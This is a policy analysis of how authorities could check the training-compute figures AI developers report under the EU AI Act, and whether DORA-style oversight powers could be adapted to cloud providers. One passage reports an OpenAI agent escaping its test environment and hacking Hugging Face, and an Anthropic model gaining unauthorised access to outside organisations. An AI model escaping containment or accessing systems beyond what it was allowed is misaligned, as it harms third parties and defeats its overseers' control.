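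Dividing a training run to stay below a reporting threshold is called compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid anti-money-laundering checks. It used to be slow because chips in different places had to exchange so much data. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes newer methods that let the chips communicate far less often. When INTELLECT-1 was trained over the internet, the sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes. By April 2026, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), start-ups had used decentralised methods to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, though these are still small compared with the largest models.

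Heim and colleagues expected structuring to be difficult in practice. If the threshold is slightly above the compute of current models and the next generation needs ten times as much, a developer would have to spread its run over more than ten large providers. Their argument is weaker for a lower threshold such as 10²⁵ FLOP, because Larkfield could split a run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP across three providers and stay below the threshold at each.

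One remedy is to combine the providers' records. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that providers share information to identify customers who buy compute from several companies, and warned that shell companies could hide the real buyer. Competitors may be reluctant, or legally unable, to exchange details about their largest customers. A public authority could instead collect each provider's figures and add them up, so that Calder would not have to show its customer list to its rivals.

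### Developers with their own data centres

Checking a developer's claim against its cloud provider's records works because the two are separate companies. But Google trains models in its own data centres, so both the claim and the records come from the same group. Some other developers have close financial ties with their cloud providers. Heim and colleagues thought such arrangements created unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, and called for more outside scrutiny, including spot checks and protection for whistleblowers.

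Ownership also changes which technical evidence an inspector can trust. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a cloud tenant, which controls only its own programs, from a hardware operator, which controls the whole machine. If Larkfield is a tenant, Calder can read the chip counters without Larkfield's help. If Larkfield owns the chips, it could send the inspector readings from a week of light use, so the method works only if the hardware itself prevents tampering. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores measurements of timing and memory behaviour for cases where neither the computer nor the chip is trustworthy. These measurements can indicate that a chip is doing real work, but they are meant to complement other evidence.

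An inspector would therefore need records from outside the group. The chip maker knows how many chips it delivered, and the electricity company knows roughly when the site was busy. Their combined records could show that a developer ran 12,000 chips hard for 60 days when it had declared only 4,000. The records could not show what the chips were doing, so a developer that declared all 12,000 but falsely claimed low utilisation would be harder to catch than one using a rented data centre.

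### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Even a perfect record of every operation would not be enough to determine a model's training compute, because only some operations count towards it. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions.

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has produced. The developer must count the compute used to generate it, including for examples it discards, unless the data is publicly accessible. For example, a developer that generates 100 non-public examples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used for all 100.

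Suppose that 150,000 of the chip-days Larkfield listed as serving customers were used to generate private training data, at 20% utilisation. That would add about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and bring Larkfield's total to 1.06 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. Chip counter readings would probably be similar in both cases, since generating training data and answering customers are both inference. Network records might help distinguish them, because answers to customers leave the data centre, while training data can stay inside it.

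The AI Act's preamble expressly names synthetic data generation as part of training compute, which left the Commission little room to exclude it. Erben and colleagues saw reasons to exclude it entirely. A developer can reuse synthetic data for several models, and an auditor may be unable to tell which parts of a dataset came from an AI model, or from which one.

Reinforcement learning combines training and inference. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer updates the model to favour the better ones. Most of the compute may go into the attempts, which look like inference. This compute should presumably count under the general rule because the attempts contribute to the model's capabilities. The compute used to train a separate scoring model need not count.

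An inspector cannot make these distinctions from a cloud provider's records, because the same chips may do all of this work within an hour. Erben and colleagues had advised against excluding particular techniques because the hardware method measures only the total number of operations. Under the Commission's exceptions, an inspector who has established that total must still rely on Larkfield's own job records to decide which operations to count.

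## What the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand and inspect

If Larkfield sells its model in the EU, the European Commission can make it explain how it arrived at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but cannot make Calder Cloud say how many chips Larkfield rented. The AI Act lets officials enter some companies' premises, but only to check AI systems, which it regulates separately from AI models.

A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is a trained program that can do many kinds of work. An AI system, such as the chatbot itself or a tool that ranks job applicants, is a product that uses a model. The Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale are lawful, supervise most AI systems.

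The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments delay the rules for high-risk systems and specify how the AI Office may inspect certain systems on site. They do not change the compute threshold, the duty to notify or the Commission's powers over models.

### What developers must report

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include the computing resources used for training (for example, the number of FLOP), the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The developer does not have to publish the documentation or submit it routinely, so the Commission may not see Larkfield's figure until it asks. Developers of free and open-source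 models are exempt from this requirement unless the model falls into the Act's "systemic risk" category, meant for the most capable models.

The Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It doesn't matter where the model was trained. A developer that trains a model in Texas and never offers it in the EU generally does not have to report to the Commission.

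The Commission's 2025 guidelines set out what compute developers should count and how accurately, and also use compute to determine who has duties. As a rough test, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A company that modifies another developer's model becomes responsible as a developer if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For Larkfield's model, this threshold would be about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP based on the reported training compute, but 8.3 × 10²⁴ if the true figure were 2.5 × 10²⁵. An understated figure could therefore give Larkfield's customers duties they should not have.

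Under Article 51, the Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic risk category if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so under the guidelines they should estimate the compute before they start. If Larkfield decided on a run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 1 March 2027, it would have to notify the Commission by 15 March, even if training continued until May.

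A developer can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, based on criteria such as the cost, duration and energy use of training. But a developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP does not have to notify the Commission, so the Commission would first need some reason to doubt the figure. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

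The duties and powers start at different times. According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
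| 2 December 2027 | Rules for AI systems in high-risk uses such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI systems in regulated products such as lifts |

### Requests for documents and information

Under *Article 91* (European Commission), the Commission can ask a developer for its technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess whether the developer complies with the Act. For Larkfield, this could include its bills from Calder, its job logs and the calculation behind the 8 × 10²⁴ figure. The Commission must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. A panel of independent scientists that advises the AI Office can prompt a request.

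Article 91 covers only "the provider of the general-purpose AI model concerned" and its representative. In the Act, a provider is the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and sells it under its own name. Calder rents out machines, so it is not the provider of Larkfield's model and does not have to answer. If Calder also sold its own model, the Commission could question it about that model, but not about Larkfield's.

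Google is the provider of the models it trains in its own data centres, so the Commission can ask it for the data centre records relevant to those models. The Commission therefore has the best access to records when they are least independent, because they come from the same company whose claims they would be used to check.

If the data centre is rented, the Commission could ask Larkfield for any records Calder has given it. Those records would be better evidence than Larkfield's word alone, but Larkfield could leave out a bill or edit a log before handing them over. It is also unclear whether Larkfield would have to ask Calder for records it does not already have.

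Calder could volunteer its records, although its contract with Larkfield might forbid this. The Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), allow for such evidence, but anyone who volunteers documents accepts that the company under investigation may get access to them. Normally only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts see the unredacted versions, so Larkfield's own staff would not learn about Calder's other business.

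### Evaluations of the model

The AI Office can evaluate a model under *Article 92* (European Commission) if the answers under Article 91 are not enough, or to investigate systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, a committee of member state representatives. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

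The implementing regulation, in force since 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, describes this access in more detail. It can include the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access the developer's own employees have. The developer must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

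Access to the weights and code would help with half of the cross-check between model size and training data. An evaluator could work out how many parameters Larkfield's model uses for each token, and so confirm or reject the figure of 100 billion. But the evaluator would need the training records to find out how many tokens Larkfield trained the model on, because the finished model does not show this.

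The rule about employees' access might help here. Larkfield's engineers can presumably log in to Calder's customer console and see which machines Larkfield rented last spring. The Commission could demand the same access and read the history directly on Calder's system. Larkfield could object that Article 92 grants access to a model, not to a cloud account's history. The objection has some force, because the implementing regulation mentions infrastructure for hosting the model but not for training it.

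### No right to enter a developer's premises

Neither article gives officials a right to enter premises to check a general-purpose model. "Access to the infrastructure" most likely means logging in rather than visiting the server room, because the phrase appears in a list of technical access such as programming interfaces and source code. The Commission adopted the implementing regulation to arrange the details of Article 92, and could not use it to create a power of entry that the Act does not contain.

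The July 2026 amendments strengthen this reading. For certain AI systems, legislators specified who may enter which buildings, what they may copy and seal, and when the police may help. They were aware of the articles on models but added nothing similar to them. The EU's general law on product inspections does not supply these powers for models either, because the AI Act applies it to AI systems.

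Larkfield could still invite officials onto its premises, and an honest developer might want to. But if Larkfield refused, the Commission would have no equivalent of DORA's power to inspect a critical provider's premises.

### Required measures and fines

Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to comply with its documentation duties, to reduce a systemic risk after an evaluation has raised serious concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In a dispute over compute, the Commission would most likely use the first power and tell Larkfield to correct its file. If the corrected figure passed 10²⁵ FLOP, the heavier duties would follow. During talks, a developer of a systemic risk model can offer commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make those commitments binding.

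In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage, for example to health. A wrong compute figure would rarely meet that test without some sign that the model was dangerous.

*Article 101* (European Commission) sets the maximum fine at 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer for infringing the Act, ignoring a request, refusing access to a model or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. It must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

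If Larkfield had a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine under the AI Act would be €60 million. DORA's daily penalty for a company of that size could reach only about €10 million over six months, and would stop once the company complied. The AI Act is also much clearer about false information. Larkfield could still owe a fine for supplying a false figure even if it corrected the figure the next morning.

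Before fining Larkfield, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. Each new investigative step restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, or longer if a court case suspends it. If Larkfield supplied a false figure on 1 June 2027, the Commission could in principle fine it as late as 1 June 2037.

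The evidence may not last ten years. A cloud provider has little reason to keep detailed chip readings that long, and the AI Act's rules on models don't let the Commission make Calder preserve them.

### The first requests, August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects developers to have checked whether their models are general-purpose and whether they pose systemic risk. Developers of systemic risk models received extra questions.

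Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies received them, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. Virkkunen did not list training compute as a subject, but it may still have come up, since a developer that says its model poses no systemic risk will normally have to show that it stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP.

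The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under DORA, a provider may decline a simple request. Article 91 of the AI Act has no voluntary category, and Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that does not comply with a request. A developer that ignored the letter because of its title would take a considerable risk, though it could argue that the wording had misled it.

Some of the requests followed two incidents in the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found the two companies' volunteered documents insufficient. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covers these incidents.

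On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). He was restating what Article 93 allows, not announcing that the Commission was about to use it. The enforcement steps in these accounts are all requests for information.

The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler. This may be the most practical way for the Office to learn what Calder's records contain, because an engineer at Calder or Larkfield could report that a figure was false. The separate public complaint form can't be used for this because it excludes infringements of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties for models (PPC Land, *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*).

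### On-site inspections of AI systems

National market surveillance authorities have much stronger powers over AI systems than the Commission has over models. Under the EU's general law on product inspections, they can arrive unannounced and enter a company's business premises. For high-risk systems, Article 74 of the AI Act also gives them full access to the documentation and the training and testing data. They can see the source code if other checks have proved insufficient.

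Since the July 2026 amendments, the AI Office has had sole responsibility for two kinds of systems. The first is systems whose developer, or another company in the same corporate group, also made the underlying model. The second is systems that are, or are built into, the very large online platforms and search engines that the EU regulates separately. Larkfield's own chatbot would be of the first kind. There are exceptions. For example, national financial supervisors remain responsible for some systems that financial institutions provide.

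For these systems, AI Office officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If someone obstructs them, the national authority must help, with the police where appropriate, and the AI Office must ask a court for authorisation if national law requires it. The AI Office can also order a company to preserve data. A company that refuses an inspection ordered by decision risks a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, which for Larkfield would be about €274,000. Under DORA the rate is 1%, and there is no provision for police help or court authorisation.

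This power does not cover Calder either. Officials may enter the premises "of the operator concerned", and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* reproduces the Act's definition of an operator: a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. A company that only rents out computing is none of these. Virtual machines in Calder's cloud would not count as Larkfield's premises, though a locked room in someone else's data centre might if Larkfield rented it and installed its own servers there.

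It is less clear whether an inspection of a system can extend to the training of its model. The AI Office may use this power only for its work on systems, and must tell the company the subject and purpose of the inspection. It could not enter Larkfield's office to inspect a chatbot's labelling and then demand the electricity bills for a training run. In the preamble to the amendments, legislators also ruled out using the broader product inspection powers to avoid these limits.

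The rules on high-risk systems offer a possible way to check what a provider has reported about a model's compute. Annex IV requires a high-risk system's documentation to describe the computing resources used to develop and train it. Suppose that in 2028 Larkfield launches a recruitment tool built on its own model. An inspector checking the tool's documentation would have a legitimate reason to ask about compute, arguably including the compute used for the model. The AI Office may use what it collects "only for the purpose of this Regulation", which means the whole AI Act, so it could probably compare the answer with what Larkfield had reported about the model.

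That route will not be available until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, and even then it will apply only within the EU and only if the developer sells a high-risk system. If a developer has a sales office in Dublin but keeps its training records in Texas, inspectors could search the entire Dublin office and learn little.

### The proposed cloud law

On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed a *Cloud and AI Development Act* (European Commission, 2026), mainly to get more data centres built. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* summary gives the aim as tripling EU capacity in five to seven years, with simpler and more uniform rules for building data centres. The proposal would also create a common way to assess how "sovereign" a cloud or AI service is, according to the European Commission's *Legislative developments* page. Public bodies could use this assessment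 when they choose suppliers. Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026) links the proposal to the EU's wish to depend less on foreign clouds.

None of these aims involves checking what a cloud's customers train. Someone assessing Calder's sovereignty would want to know who owns it, which countries' laws it must obey and who can access its customers' data, but would have little reason to ask how many chips Larkfield had in May. However, the aims alone do not determine which records an authority could demand, and the Parliament and the Council can still change the text.

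Energy rules come closer to capturing physical evidence of a training run. Operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must already report their yearly energy use to an EU database. Arthur Cox's *EU tech sovereignty package implications* says the Commission may consider further legislation on how data centres fit into the energy system. If each of Larkfield's 12,000 chips drew one kilowatt, including cooling, 60 days of training would use about 17 gigawatt-hours. That might stand out in the yearly total of a site built for one developer, but at a shared site like Calder's it would be combined with other customers' use.

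## Applying DORA's powers to a cloud provider that hosts AI training

Suppose Larkfield, an AI developer, rents 12,000 chips in Calder Cloud's German data centre, next to a hall that processes banks' payments. Under DORA, inspectors could check the power supply that the two halls share, but they almost certainly could not make Calder disclose how many chips Larkfield rented. A new law modelled on DORA could give an authority that power. Its drafters would have to adapt DORA's approach, though, because DORA's overseers look for weaknesses that still exist, and a training run is usually over before anyone doubts the reported number of chips.

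### Whether DORA reaches a training cluster

A training cluster is a set of chips networked to train one model together. When Calder rents one to Larkfield, it serves a customer that DORA does not regulate. The European Supervisory Authorities' guide excludes issues with such services from the oversight.

One could argue the opposite, because the guide has no legal force and Article 39 lets inspectors examine systems "contributing to" ICT services for financial entities. It does not require these to be the inspected company's own services. If Larkfield sells the finished model to banks, the cluster contributed, in the ordinary sense of the word, to a service that banks use.

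This reading needs a limit, because it would also cover the factory that made Calder's servers. Article 39 applies only to "relevant" systems, and the Lead Overseer may inspect them only to carry out its duties, which concern the ICT risk that a provider poses to financial entities. Once training ends, Calder could scrap the whole cluster without interrupting any bank's service.

The argument is stronger if training is ongoing. Suppose Larkfield has a model that screens card payments for fraud and retrains it every week on Calder's chips. An intruder in the cluster could teach the model to ignore payments to certain accounts. The overseers could reasonably ask who has access to the cluster and how Calder would notice an intruder, but knowing the number of FLOP would not help them answer either question.

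An overseer could also argue, more inventively, that the model's legal position is a continuity risk. Unless' *Model access is a supply chain* (2026), an opinion article on a company blog, points out that a regulator can now restrict a model from the EU market, and concludes that choosing a model has become a decision about a supplier. If Larkfield understated its training compute, the Commission might eventually restrict the model, and the banks that relied on it would lose a service. The overseer could ask Calder for the compute figure on that basis. Calder could answer, with good reason, that Larkfield's legal compliance is not a risk it manages.

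### If the overseers designated Larkfield itself

That answer would not help Larkfield if it were itself a critical provider. Business Quarter reported that officials think AI developers are likely to become critical providers in future. If Larkfield were one, the overseers could enter its offices, summon its representatives and demand its records. Article 37 also covers information about companies to which a critical provider has outsourced operational functions, so the overseers could probably ask for Larkfield's contract with Calder and the usage statements that came with it.

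Examiners might even have reason to examine the training. DORA's assessment covers data integrity, testing and governance, and a bank would want to know whether anyone could have tampered with a model before the bank bought it. To check this, examiners would look at many of the records that an inspector of training compute needs, such as job logs and lists of who could alter the code.

But they would be reading those records for a different purpose. If they noticed that the chip time did not fit the reported 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, they could recommend that Larkfield check its regulatory filings more carefully, but they could not decide what the true figure was. They would also need a separate legal basis to report the mismatch to the AI Office. Article 47 of DORA lets financial authorities agree with the EU's cybersecurity authorities on how to exchange information and coordinate inspections, but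 it has no similar provision for the authorities that supervise AI.

Designation would also miss some of the most important developers. The financial overseers would have no reason to designate a company that trained the largest model in Europe but sold it only to film studios and drug makers.

### Choosing which providers to oversee

Suppose legislators copied DORA into a new law on training compute and gave a public authority the job of checking developers' figures against cloud records. In the invented case, Calder's records show enough chip time for about three times the compute Larkfield reported, assuming a typical 40% utilisation.

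The authority would first have to choose which providers to oversee. The drafters could keep DORA's procedure for this, including the yearly list, the six weeks a provider has to reply, and the counting of a corporate group as a whole. They would need new criteria, because DORA's numerical tests identify providers on which a large share of a sector depends, and would still do so if "banks" were replaced with "AI developers". A developer with something to hide needs only one cluster and has good reason to choose a small provider, which those tests could miss.

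The new test would need to measure capacity. About 3,200 chips of Calder's type, running at 40% utilisation, could do 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. If European clouds rented out two million such chips (an invented total), a provider with 3,200 would have 0.16% of the market. That is far below a 10% threshold, but a rule covering every provider that can link 3,200 of these chips in one cluster would include that provider. The authority would have to lower the 3,200 figure as chips became faster.

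Several smaller rules in DORA would also do damage if the drafters copied them unchanged.

| Rule in DORA | Effect in a law on training compute |
|---|---|
| Exempts companies that supply ICT services only within their own group | A developer that trains in its group's own data centres would escape |
| Exempts providers working in one member state for customers active only there | A national cloud could host a very large run for a national developer without oversight |
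| Gives a foreign provider 12 months after designation to set up an EU subsidiary | Six runs as long as Larkfield's could finish one after another in that time |
| Relies on registers that the customers keep | The developers under examination would supply the list of places to look |

The last rule is the hardest to replace. Banks have little reason to hide a cloud contract from their supervisors, but a dishonest developer might leave out the contract that matters. The authority would need cloud providers to report which customers rent the most chips, and could compare the reports with chip makers' sales records to find providers that had not reported.

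### Demanding the records

Of DORA's powers, a request by decision would transfer best. The authority would state its legal basis and purpose, list the records it wanted and set a deadline. Calder would have to produce Larkfield's bills, the allocation logs for the 60 days and the traffic records for the cluster. A legal duty to answer would also protect Calder from a claim that it had broken its confidentiality agreement with Larkfield. Calder may lack that protection if it volunteers the files.

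The drafters would have to redefine what information is "necessary". Under DORA, the information overseers request must be connected to the risk for financial entities. The new law would have to list checking a developer's figure as a separate purpose, and should probably limit each request to one model and one period. Otherwise the authority could ask Calder for its whole customer list out of curiosity.

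A bigger problem is that a provider could erase its logs before any penalty begins. DORA gives a provider at least 30 days before a daily penalty can begin, and does not specify how long it must keep its logs. Suppose Calder overwrites detailed chip readings after 30 days. Larkfield's run ends on 1 May and the authority sends its demand on 10 May. Calder erases the last readings on 31 May, but a penalty could not begin until 9 June. This could happen without any misconduct if nobody remembered to change an automatic setting.

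The new law would therefore need to require cloud providers to routinely keep certain records for every large cluster, perhaps for two years after a run, and let the regulator order them to preserve all other records immediately. The EU has already given the AI Office a similar power for its inspections of some AI systems.

The authority should also put the same questions to Calder and Larkfield on the same morning. DORA's overseers normally question the company whose risks they are assessing, but a compute check depends on comparing two companies' answers, which is much less useful if one has seen the other's first.

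Finally, the new law should allow only officials working on the case to receive copies of each request. Under DORA, copies go to the supervisors of the provider's financial customers, which could reveal to dozens of offices that Larkfield was under suspicion.

### Inspecting a run that has ended

If the records leave doubts, the authority could visit the data hall. Under DORA, an inspector who doubts a provider's backups can ask an engineer to restore one, but nobody can ask Larkfield to repeat its spring training run. By the time inspectors arrive, another customer will probably be using the chips.

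On site, the inspectors could still confirm that the cluster has 12,000 chips by counting 1,500 servers with eight chips each. They could watch an engineer search the allocation records, as they might at any cloud provider. They could also run Larkfield's training program for an hour on some of the same chips and measure its speed. If it reached 41% utilisation, Larkfield would struggle to explain why utilisation was only 13% in the spring. However, a small group of chips may look more efficient than a large one because it spends less time exchanging results.

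Article 39 would give inspectors nearly all the authority they need to inspect a cloud provider that hosts AI training, once drafters replaced its reference to services for financial entities. DORA's exception for cases where notice would defeat the inspection could stay almost as worded, since a provider warned of an inspection could alter its logs. The duties to consult and inform other authorities beforehand would need a similar exception, because they suit a planned review of backups better than a surprise visit.

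Surprise inspections would matter less if Calder had to commit to its records as it made them. Each midnight, it could compute a hash, or short check code, of that day's allocation log and send only the hash to the authority. The hash would reveal nothing about Calder's customers, but inspectors could use it months later to check whether the log had been changed. This method would not detect a log that Calder had falsified before computing the hash.

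The drafters would also have to decide whether inspectors may see customers' content. A compute inspector, unlike a bank overseer, might need to see some of it, especially Larkfield's checkpoints. These are saved copies of the model, and they are what a thief would most want to steal. A sensible rule would require the authority to use bills, logs and interviews first, and to justify any further step in a new decision.

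### From a recommendation to a finding

DORA's non-binding recommendations make sense for questions such as how to protect a backup, on which engineers can reasonably disagree. But whether a model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train is a question of fact. If an authority thinks Larkfield's figure is too low, recommending a higher one would not settle the matter, and neither would Larkfield's reasons for preferring its own.

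Recommendations would still be useful for Calder's own practices, such as storing logs where the sales team cannot reach them, but the new law would need to provide for a binding finding on the disputed figure. The authority would often have to decide whether the records support the report, contradict it, or are inconclusive. The third result would be common, because bills give only an upper limit and the developer may hold the only job logs. If the law did not allow for that result, officials would be tempted to treat a missing log as evidence of either innocence or guilt.

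DORA's 60-day period for replying to a recommendation could become the time Larkfield has to account for chip-days that the authority could not match to any declared use. Larkfield would need a stronger right to be heard than DORA gives a provider's customers, because it would suffer the consequences of evidence that Calder supplied.

DORA's enforcement method would not transfer, because it works through the supervisors of the provider's customers. Larkfield's customers may be retailers and hospitals with no common supervisor. The authority would do better to send its finding to the Commission, which can already fine a developer and make it correct its documentation. The new law would have to expressly permit this, and Article 47 of DORA is a reasonable model for the clause.

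### Penalties for withheld and false records

The daily penalty would be effective against a provider that has the records but refuses to hand them over. It is useless against one that has destroyed them, since the provider can no longer produce them, and too weak against one that has fabricated them.

DORA's maximum penalty could be less than a provider's revenue from a single customer. Suppose Calder charges €2 per chip-hour, so Larkfield pays about €35 million for its 60 days. If Calder's yearly turnover is €5 billion, DORA's daily penalty could reach about €137,000, or €25 million over six months. Calder could refuse to hand over the records of one run, pay the maximum penalty for the full six months, and still have €10 million of Larkfield's money left before its costs. It might also be more likely to keep Larkfield as a customer.

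The new law would need a one-off fine for false or destroyed records that remains due after the company corrects itself. The drafters could take much of the wording from DORA's provisions on financial entities. Article 51 has national authorities consider the profits a bank gained, the losses it avoided and its financial strength when they penalise it. Article 50 lets them penalise the responsible managers as well, subject to national law. A fine based on what Calder earned from Larkfield would deter it far better than one based on the number of days it delayed.

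The authority should reserve the heaviest fines for intentional falsehoods. A provider that fears a ruinous fine for an honest logging error might keep fewer logs, which would leave the authority with less evidence.

### Clusters outside the EU

If Larkfield trained its model in Texas, Article 36 would be the weakest part of a law that copied DORA's powers. Overseers can use the article's powers outside the EU only if there is a direct connection with services for EU financial entities, the provider consents, and the foreign authority does not object. The drafters could replace the first condition with a connection to a model on the EU market.

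Deleting the consent rule would achieve little, because an EU law cannot give an official the right to enter a building in Texas. But legislators can set conditions for selling in Europe, as DORA's rule on EU subsidiaries already does. A law on training compute could let a developer sell a large model in the EU only if the operator of the cluster had agreed before the training run to produce records and admit inspectors. Calder would then give its consent while it still wanted Larkfield's business, rather than being asked for it after the run, when it had something to lose.

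If a visit failed, a compute authority could go further than DORA's rule of proceeding on the facts available, and assume that every rented chip trained the model at 40% utilisation unless the developer showed otherwise. For Larkfield, this would give 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the AI Act's threshold. The assumption would often overstate the compute used, giving an honest developer a reason to open its records. The law would need to let the developer rebut it with other evidence, especially if a foreign government had refused the visit.

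The US government might well object to European officials inspecting an American AI cluster on site. DORA helps a little, because cooperation arrangements must allow a representative of the foreign authority to join an inspection if needed. American officials might accept a visit more readily if one of them were present and could stop the inspectors from seeing more than the case required.

DORA's rule for collecting penalties also needs a small change. It applies the civil procedure of the member state where the inspection takes place, but Texas is not in a member state. For inspections outside the EU, the new law should apply the civil procedure of the country where the provider has its EU subsidiary.

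### What voluntary access achieved at Anthropic

Some AI developers already let outsiders examine their internal records. METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, including data on training compute. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models for the work.

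METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning. METR disclosed that Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it added a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

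The access was still valuable. Anthropic had published a report on the risks of its models in August, and METR also saw a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up of its research from AI, though one that still fell short of a doubling. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator from the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. The two versions differ more in emphasis than in fact, but emphasis can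 determine how readers understand the result when the threshold is a round number.

Compelled access would not have put the redacted evidence before the public either. DORA's overseers work under professional secrecy and keep their recommendations confidential, so outsiders might have learned less from them than from METR. Compulsion changes who decides that a review takes place and what the reviewer can do about a refusal. Anthropic invited METR, and it had also signed an accord at the White House in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains. A developer in Larkfield's position could choose not to invite anyone.

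Depending on an invitation also affects the reviewer. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on an earlier pilot with several companies, METR says that it needed good relationships with the companies, so it offered them a "silent exit option" and contested redactions only above a relatively high bar. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by what it published. But a silent exit is the option that a company with a false figure would most want, and an authority that could demand the records would not need to offer it.

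A legal power could easily undermine the openness that voluntary access allows. Anthropic describes METR's access as like an employee's, and people probably speak more freely to an invited colleague than to an official who can fine their company. An authority bound to one stated purpose would also see less. METR's arrangement may therefore work better than an inspection for a broad question, such as how fast a company's research is accelerating. But the authority needs to be able to require access when it is checking a single number that a developer has reported to a regulator.

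### The case for reusing the design

In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed checks on compute customers, modelled on the "know your customer" rules that banks follow to prevent money laundering. Under DORA, officials could visit the provider to check whether its records are right, which both this proposal and the later work of Heim, Fist and colleagues need.

Building on DORA oversight would also save time. The largest cloud providers already have a contact point for the overseers, a secure channel for documents, and examiners who are learning how their control software works. A new authority might spend its first year setting up these arrangements. However, they cover only providers that matter to banks, so the overseers may have no relationship with a company that rents out only AI chips. The financial examiners also could not simply pass on their files, because they obtained them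 for another purpose.

DORA's legislators were wary of extending it, but they wrote that it should cover cloud companies "in the absence of a Union horizontal framework establishing a digital oversight authority". This wording leaves room for a broader authority, which could take over DORA's oversight relationships with cloud companies instead of duplicating them.

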